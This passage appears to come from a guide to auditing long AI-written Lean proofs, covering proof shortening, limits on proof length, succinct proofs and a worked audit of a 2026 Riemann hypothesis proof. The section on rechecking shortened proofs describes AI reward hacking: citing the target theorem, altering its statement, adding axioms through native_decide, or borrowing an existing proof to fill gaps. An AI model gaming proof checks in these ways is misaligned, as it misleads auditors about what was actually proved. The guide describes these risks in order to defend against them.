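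The researchers trained a fairly small model specifically to shorten proofs. It proposed four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. They then trained the model on the valid versions that were at least 20% shorter, and repeated the process. No person had to supply examples. To shorten a new proof, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and tries to shorten it further.

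Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, used an existing language model without training it further. They gave it access to a database of 9,237 rewriting strategies, each with notes on when to apply it, how it affects compilation time and which versions of Lean it works with. Here are the average reductions in length from the two studies:

| Proofs | Gu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
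|---|---|---|
| miniF2F: 194 AI-written proofs of mostly school-level competition problems | 88% | 88% |
| PutnamBench: 75 AI-written proofs of university competition problems | 57% | 70% |
| Samples from four research projects, written by people | Not tested | 20–34% |

These averages give every proof equal weight, and longer proofs shrank proportionally less, so the averages overstate how much text was cut. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the average miniF2F proof shrank by 78%, from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof by 45%, from 1,468 to 811. The system also shortened four AI-written solutions from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 44% to 54%, but the longest still had over 20,000 tokens.

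The research proofs may have shrunk less because people had already tidied them. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason: these proofs depend heavily on other results, so a model has to understand much more before it can change anything. Either way, the table is a poor guide to how far a long AI-written research proof would shrink.

Shortening usually made proofs faster to compile. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs became more than 10% faster, but the running time of one of the miniF2F proofs rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. Its theorem is that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then their sum is at least 72. If the sum were smaller, both numbers would be at most 71. The original proof went through the 71 possible values of m and ruled out 69 of them before it tried values of n. The shortened version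 left out the line that ruled them out, so it tried every value of n for every value of m, a total of 5,041 pairs.

Lu and colleagues saw the same problem. When their system optimized only for proof length, the ratio of new to old compilation time averaged about two across miniF2F proofs, because a few proofs became many times slower, although total compilation time fell. When the system also used records of how each strategy affected compilation time, it cut that time by an average of 30%.

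Shorter proofs can also be more likely to keep compiling after software updates. Ten Lean releases later, 166 of Lu and colleagues' 194 shortened miniF2F proofs still compiled, compared with 140 of the originals. On PutnamBench, however, the originals did better. An auditor who expects to rebuild a proof from source years later should test that particular proof rather than assume the shorter version will last longer.

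Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition, scored proofs equally on length, compilation work and compatibility with different Lean versions. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winner of the track for open-source models. An AI agent worked on 60 proofs for about 48 hours and reached an average score of 82.07 out of 100. A program then tried sixteen kinds of automatic cleanup, such as deleting unused claims and merging identical branches. It improved 28 of the proofs but raised the average score by only 0.11; most of the improvement had come from the agent's search.

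### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether you can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They divided the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors worked through in about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

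Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate instead, which is about 3,000 times smaller. The certificate leaves out material that a program can regenerate, so anyone checking the proof has to rebuild it first. *Nature* reported at the time that rebuilding and checking the proof would still take about 30,000 hours of processor time.

Programs that check this kind of proof can also trim it. They start at the final contradiction and work backward, marking each step it depends on, then discard the rest. This can remove a great deal, because a solver records many facts that the proof doesn't need. But trimming only deletes steps, and what remains is still a very long list of cases that doesn't explain why 7,825 is the limit.

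Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later formalized the result in the proof assistant Coq. Heule and his colleagues had used symmetry to simplify the problem before giving it to their solver. The Coq proof confirmed that these simplifications were valid and that the solver's formula expressed the coloring problem. An auditor needs both facts, since a checker that reads only the solver's proof can't detect a mistake in the formula.

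### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze asked for his proof to be checked by computer. In response, a team led by Johan Commelin formalized it in Lean, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The team had checked the most difficult part by June 2021 and finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

The original argument used a complicated object called a Breen–Deligne resolution. The usual proof that such resolutions exist relies on results from another field and doesn't produce one explicitly. Commelin noticed that Scholze's argument needed only a few of the resolution's properties, and that a simpler object, which the team could write down explicitly, had them too. The team used this object instead, so they no longer had to formalize the theory behind the resolution.

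According to the slides from Lean, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This was possible because a proof assistant tracks exactly what each part of an argument has to establish, so someone can replace one part and immediately see whether the rest still works. Unlike trimming, this simplification also helped people understand the mathematics. Scholze wrote that the project had taught him what makes his proof work.

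### Why nobody can promise a short proof

There is no general way to calculate, from a theorem's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement of n symbols was a theorem by checking every text of up to f(n) symbols to see whether it was a proof of that statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for ordinary logic, and the same is true of any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of n symbols have no proof as short as f(n) symbols.

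Stronger axioms can shorten proofs enormously. Gödel published this result, now called his speed-up theorem, in 1936. To see how it can happen, take a consistent system S that can do ordinary arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

If S had such a proof, S could also verify that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence and make S inconsistent. So the sentence is true, and it has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. S can still prove it by checking that no shorter text is a proof. A stronger system that can prove S consistent needs only the argument in this paragraph, which takes perhaps a few pages to formalize.

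An auditor shouldn't treat this as a free way to shorten a proof, because each new axiom enlarges the trusted base.

Even when a short proof exists, finding it can be very hard. *Minimum Propositional Proof Length Is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* (Michael Alekhnovich, Sam Buss, Shlomo Moran and Toniann Pitassi, 2001) shows that this is true even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not". Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient program can always estimate the length of the shortest proof to within a factor of two, or any other fixed factor. This also rules out an efficient program that always finds a proof at most twice as long as the shortest, because the length of that proof would provide such an estimate.

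These results are about the worst cases, so they imply very little about any particular AI-written proof. A theorem that someone has already proved may not be one of those cases. Its shortest proof can't be longer than the existing one and may be far shorter. The experiments above show that current AI proofs often contain a lot of unnecessary text, and nothing in logic prevents its removal.

The results imply that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always tell whether a proof is close to the shortest possible. A program could check every shorter text, but for a long proof this would take far too long. If an AI system reduces a proof to 100,000 lines and cannot shorten it further, that is weak evidence that the theorem needs 100,000 lines, because a new definition might still reduce the proof to a thousand. A theorem may also have no readable proof. Nobody knows whether the Pythagorean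 triples result has a proof that a person could follow, and a mathematician could spend years looking for one without learning whether one exists.

### Shortening the check instead

A long proof can also be made much quicker to check without shortening it. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a complete formal proof rewritten in a code that spreads every error over the whole text. A verifier reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If the statement has no proof of the given length, the text fails each test with a probability of at least one half, whatever it contains. The chance that the text passes 20 independent tests is then less than one in a million. Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992 that every formal proof can be encoded this way, a result known as the PCP theorem.

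Encoding a list of numbers with a polynomial can spread an error through almost the whole encoding. For any list of 1,000 numbers, there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 that takes those values at the points 1 to 1,000. The encoding lists the polynomial's values at a million points. Two lists that differ in even one number give different polynomials, which can agree at no more than 999 points. Their encodings therefore differ in more than 99.9% of places, so checking one place at random will almost certainly reveal the difference. If the original lists differ in only one number, checking a random place in them would reveal it only one time in a thousand. A real system also has to test that the text is a correctly formed encoding and that the numbers it encodes follow the rules of logic.

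This solves the main problem with sampling an ordinary written argument, which is that a single wrong step is easy to miss. But it requires encoding a complete formal proof, and the encoding is longer than the original. The verifier also has to know that the encoded text won't change in response to the questions.

Succinct cryptographic proofs deal with that last problem. The person with the proof encodes it and commits to the whole encoding using a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. A further hash calculation selects the positions to reveal, so nobody can pick convenient ones. The published proof consists of the fingerprint, the revealed values and evidence that they match the fingerprint. It takes up between a few hundred bytes and several hundred kilobytes, depending on the method, and an ordinary computer can usually verify it in well under a second.

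Trusting a proof of this kind requires additional assumptions. The proof is convincing only if nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography. Some methods also require a setup procedure that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could produce convincing proofs of false statements. The verifier also has to trust that the system correctly encodes the rules of the proof assistant, because an error in the encoding would have the same effect as a soundness bug in a checker.

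Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built such a system for Lean and described it in *zkPi* (2024). It handled more than half the theorems they tested from Lean's standard library within a few minutes each, but only about 14% of those from Mathlib. The system is far from able to handle a proof of several million lines, though AI systems and better cryptography may narrow the gap.

Even a perfect system of this kind would help most auditors only a little. It could show that someone has a Lean proof of a given statement, but the auditor would still have to judge the statement. It would also reveal almost nothing about why the theorem is true, and many such systems are designed to reveal nothing at all. Someone who has the proof export can run an independent checker instead, which requires fewer assumptions. Succinct proofs make more sense when the author wants to keep the proof secret,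 or when many people with little computing power want to verify it.

### Rechecking the shortened proof

A shortened proof is a new proof, so an auditor has to check it again from the beginning, however small the changes seem. It is worth keeping both versions, because a mistake in the shortened one doesn't invalidate the original.

Rewarding an AI system for short proofs also gives it new incentives to take shortcuts. If an earlier file already contains the theorem, the shortest possible proof is to cite it. Milikic and colleagues therefore reject any attempt in which the preceding code already defines the target theorem. They also check that each new version leaves the theorem's statement unchanged. Another shortcut is `native_decide`, which can replace pages of reasoning with one word but adds an axiom.

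If shortening a proof improves a definition used in the target statement, the auditor should keep the old definition there and require the code to include a proof that the two are equivalent.

The auditor should compare the shortened proof with the target statement in the exact file from the first audit, not in a new file supplied by whoever shortened the proof.

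## A worked audit: the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The audit of Alpöge's proof took only about a day from release to verdict, because the target statement was already in Mathlib, the checkers were ready, and dozens of people wanted to run them.

### What the hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates 78,628, which is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula stays similarly accurate for larger numbers. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error at any x from 2,657 upward is less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 550 at one million.

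Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one smooth way to extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. (A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and a is its real part.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have real part ½.

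### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code on his website, but no written proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

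The note does give the general idea, in a passage that thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

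To show that a zero is repeated, you take derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge instead uses a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since described the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple example, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ but smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero.

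None of this helps much with deciding whether the proof is correct. For that, the auditors used Buzzard's four questions.

### Reading Mathlib's definition

The first question is whether the formal statement is right. This is Mathlib's definition:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

It says that every complex number s satisfying three conditions has real part ½. Each part needs checking:

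- `riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean reads `1 / 2` as a real number too. Between natural numbers, `1 / 2` would round down to 0.

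The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because a function in Lean must return something for every input. If Mathlib had set ζ(1) to 0 and omitted this condition, the formal hypothesis would be false, since 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part. Mathlib's definition actually makes ζ(1) about −0.98, and the library includes a proof that this is not zero. The condition therefore excludes no zeros, but it means readers don't have to know what value Lean assigns to ζ(1).

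The remaining definition to check is `riemannZeta` itself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this theory in Mathlib. The definition is hard to read because it goes through a more general family of functions and several layers of integrals. An auditor can avoid most of that work by reading two theorems instead. The first is that `riemannZeta s` equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. The second is that `riemannZeta` is differentiable, as a function of a complex number, everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the zeta function at every point except 1.

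Mathlib's version of the sum starts at n = 0, where the term divides by zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so this term adds nothing and the sum is still correct.

Loeffler and Stoll did not try to prove that their formal version of the hypothesis is equivalent to an earlier one by Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich. Such a proof would have been a good test, but the two theorems about `riemannZeta` make it much less necessary. Head Topics reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran a similar test after the release, using Alpöge's theorem to try to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

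### Rebuilding the library

Sutherland published a log of the checks and updated it as they finished. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, says a full build takes 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein repeated the checks at Waterloo and found no errors either, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which ITHome reproduces, says that dozens of people had compiled the library by 21 November and got the same proof export. One rebuild ran on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that this rebuild's export matched byte for byte across more than 61.5 billion bytes, about ten times the size of Mathlib's export in the Lean Kernel Arena.

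The match shows that people in different places were checking the same proof, and that nothing on one person's machine had changed it. It is not evidence that the proof is valid, since an invalid proof would also export the same way every time.

### Comparing the statement and listing the axioms

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

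Sutherland checked five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This means that their proofs don't use `sorry` or native evaluation anywhere, and that Alpöge didn't assume a well-known conjecture.

### Running the checkers

The fourth question is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. These are the results from Sutherland's log and the joint statement:

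| Check | Result | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron, on the full export | Accepted | None |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted | None |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted | None |
| Official kernel, on the full export | Unfinished on 22 November | None |
| End-to-end check | Unfinished on 22 November | None |

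Parallel processing could explain con-leche's suspiciously short time. In the Arena, con-leche needs about 17 minutes of processor time for Mathlib alone, but it can presumably share the work among many processors. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the export, about 55 processors could do it in just over three minutes, and a large server could plausibly have that many.

Five files initially failed in lean4lean because they reached its limit on the number of calculation steps. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Raising it does not weaken the check, because the limit only determines when the checker stops.

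Volunteers also ran their own checkers. Jay names two, Tenet (written in C#) and tenet-jvm (written in Java). Their names suggest that they are related, so an auditor shouldn't count them as independent checks without looking at where the code came from.

The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but *Гипотеза Римана* reports that on 22 November Sutherland's log still showed the official kernel's run on the full export as unfinished. Someone else may have completed a run by then, or the joint statement may refer to the file-by-file check. Root.cz's account of the period up to 30 November reports further successful checks but mentions neither of the two unfinished ones, so it is unclear whether they were ever completed.

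The discrepancy hardly affects the verdict. The official kernel had already accepted every file separately, and con-leche and con-ron, which had accepted the whole export, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with this guarantee as well, but in the joint statement it applies only to the other two.) Still, a statement that certifies a proof should list exactly which runs have finished and which version of each checker was used. The joint statement omits the version numbers and refers readers to Sutherland's page for details. Versions matter because a week-old nanoda had helped to let the false Collatz disproof through four months earlier.

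The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time or if Mathlib's definition were incorrect. Understanding AI's conclusion covers only the first possibility. No checker can confirm that the definition is correct, but the separate evidence for it is also strong.

### What the audit certifies

The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves a generalized version, and the evidence for that comes from Sutherland's log.

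The generalized version concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like this one:

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + 1/9ˢ − …

The signs follow a repeating pattern called a character. Here the pattern has length 4, called its *modulus*, and it separates primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 from those that leave remainder 3. Other characters do the same for other divisors, and their values can be complex numbers.

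The formal statement needs more care than the one for zeta. Copying the zeta version and replacing only the function would give a false statement. With modulus 2, for example, one L-function is the sum of 1/nˢ over odd n, which equals (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). The first factor is zero when s is about 9.06i, which has real part 0. A correct version therefore covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1.

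Nobody could have proved the false version, so the greater risk is that the statement covers too little, for example by leaving out some characters. unwire.hk reports that the verified theorem covers all moduli and characters.

The result does not cover other families of L-functions, such as those attached to elliptic curves, and menow.fr warns against presenting it as a solution of every version of the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that he expects the method to prove the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis" too.

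On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of those other functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of two classes of number fields. (A number field is a number system made by adding roots of a polynomial to the fractions.) Root.cz reports that an independent build succeeded the next day, and that the code uses three disclosed axioms taken from published theorems. Until someone confirms that these axioms match the theorems exactly, Axiom's result is much less secure than Alpöge's.

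### Criticism of the release and of the audit

Most criticism has been about how Alpöge released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it, in an article quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects more reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing anything. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer.

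These complaints are reasonable, but they aren't reasons to think the theorem is false. Before the checks were complete, James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent". His main concern was that a Lean check might verify a different statement from the intended one, and the statement comparison has since addressed that. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

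The audit has attracted little criticism. Root.cz mentions some objections about terminology and technical details, but no documented error that would undermine the proof. The lack of one is more informative here than it would be for an obscure theorem, because anyone who found such an error would have become famous.

### The short versions

A volunteer project called rh-trim tried to map and shorten the library. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the library. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code barely shortened the library, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

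On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two rewritten versions:

| Version | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable | About 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | About 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The widely reported reduction of 99.56% seems to compare only the lines of code in the compact version with all the lines in the original. Counting all lines in both versions gives a reduction of about 99.35%. An ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact version in one or two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

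The new versions prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November without finding an error, according to the news article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

The compact version is also evidence against a hidden exploit. Gopinathan reduced the false Collatz disproof to a short proof of `False`. If Alpöge's proof had relied on a similar bug, trying to make it as short as possible would probably have produced a similarly short proof, but Sernau's team still needed 76,000 lines. This argument isn't conclusive, because the same company and AI model produced both proofs, and the team may have rewritten the mathematics without touching any exploit.

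Reading the original's 15 million lines of code at a minute a line would take one person about 125 years of full-time work. The compact version's 76,000 lines would take under eight months. But that version was written to be short, so anyone who wants to understand the argument should probably start with the readable version.

### Attempts to explain it

Several people are trying to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein is writing his exposition with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can follow. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published 1,687 pages, and Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared a 1,155-page version. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

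Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians can get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and possibly below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Jay estimates that the compact code corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, but this has no real basis because it scales down a 250,000-page figure that Alpöge made up as a joke. The estimate falls between the lengths of the two long expositions by coincidence.

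The checks on the Lean proof don't cover any of these expositions, so each needs its own audit.

### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another one, which people have to check by reading. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. It is 940 pages long, according to thezvi.

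Masullo says the draft is incomplete and "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, and says it takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. Conrad also says Masullo avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

Machines had checked every step of Alpöge's proof within days, but nobody could explain it. Experts have spent months reading Masullo's proof, which he can explain, and still have not reached a verdict. Conrad knows both the field and the author, so his opinion has some value, but it concerns an unfinished text.

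Alpöge's result does not settle whether Masullo's proof is right, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. It could also make Masullo's draft harder to audit. If someone asked an AI system to formalize the draft, the system could fill a gap by citing or imitating the existing Lean proof, and Lean would accept the formalization. The auditor would have to forbid Alpöge's library and compare the intermediate lemmas with the draft.

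If the draft holds up, mathematicians will have a second proof by different methods, and one that at least its author understands.

### The Clay Institute's requirements

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, but passing a Lean check is not enough to win the million-dollar prize. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly. A solution must first appear in a refereed journal or a similar outlet. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept it, before the institute considers an award.

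According to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, the rules let the institute's board accept a less formal kind of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. The institute has also moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of "Active problems". This move means only that the institute is following a serious claim, although the article's headline says that it has recognized the solution.

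The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), last modified on 4 December, calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems.

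The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far. It went to Grigori Perelman in 2010, more than seven years after he posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and he declined it. Even if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a qualifying publication in December 2026, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.
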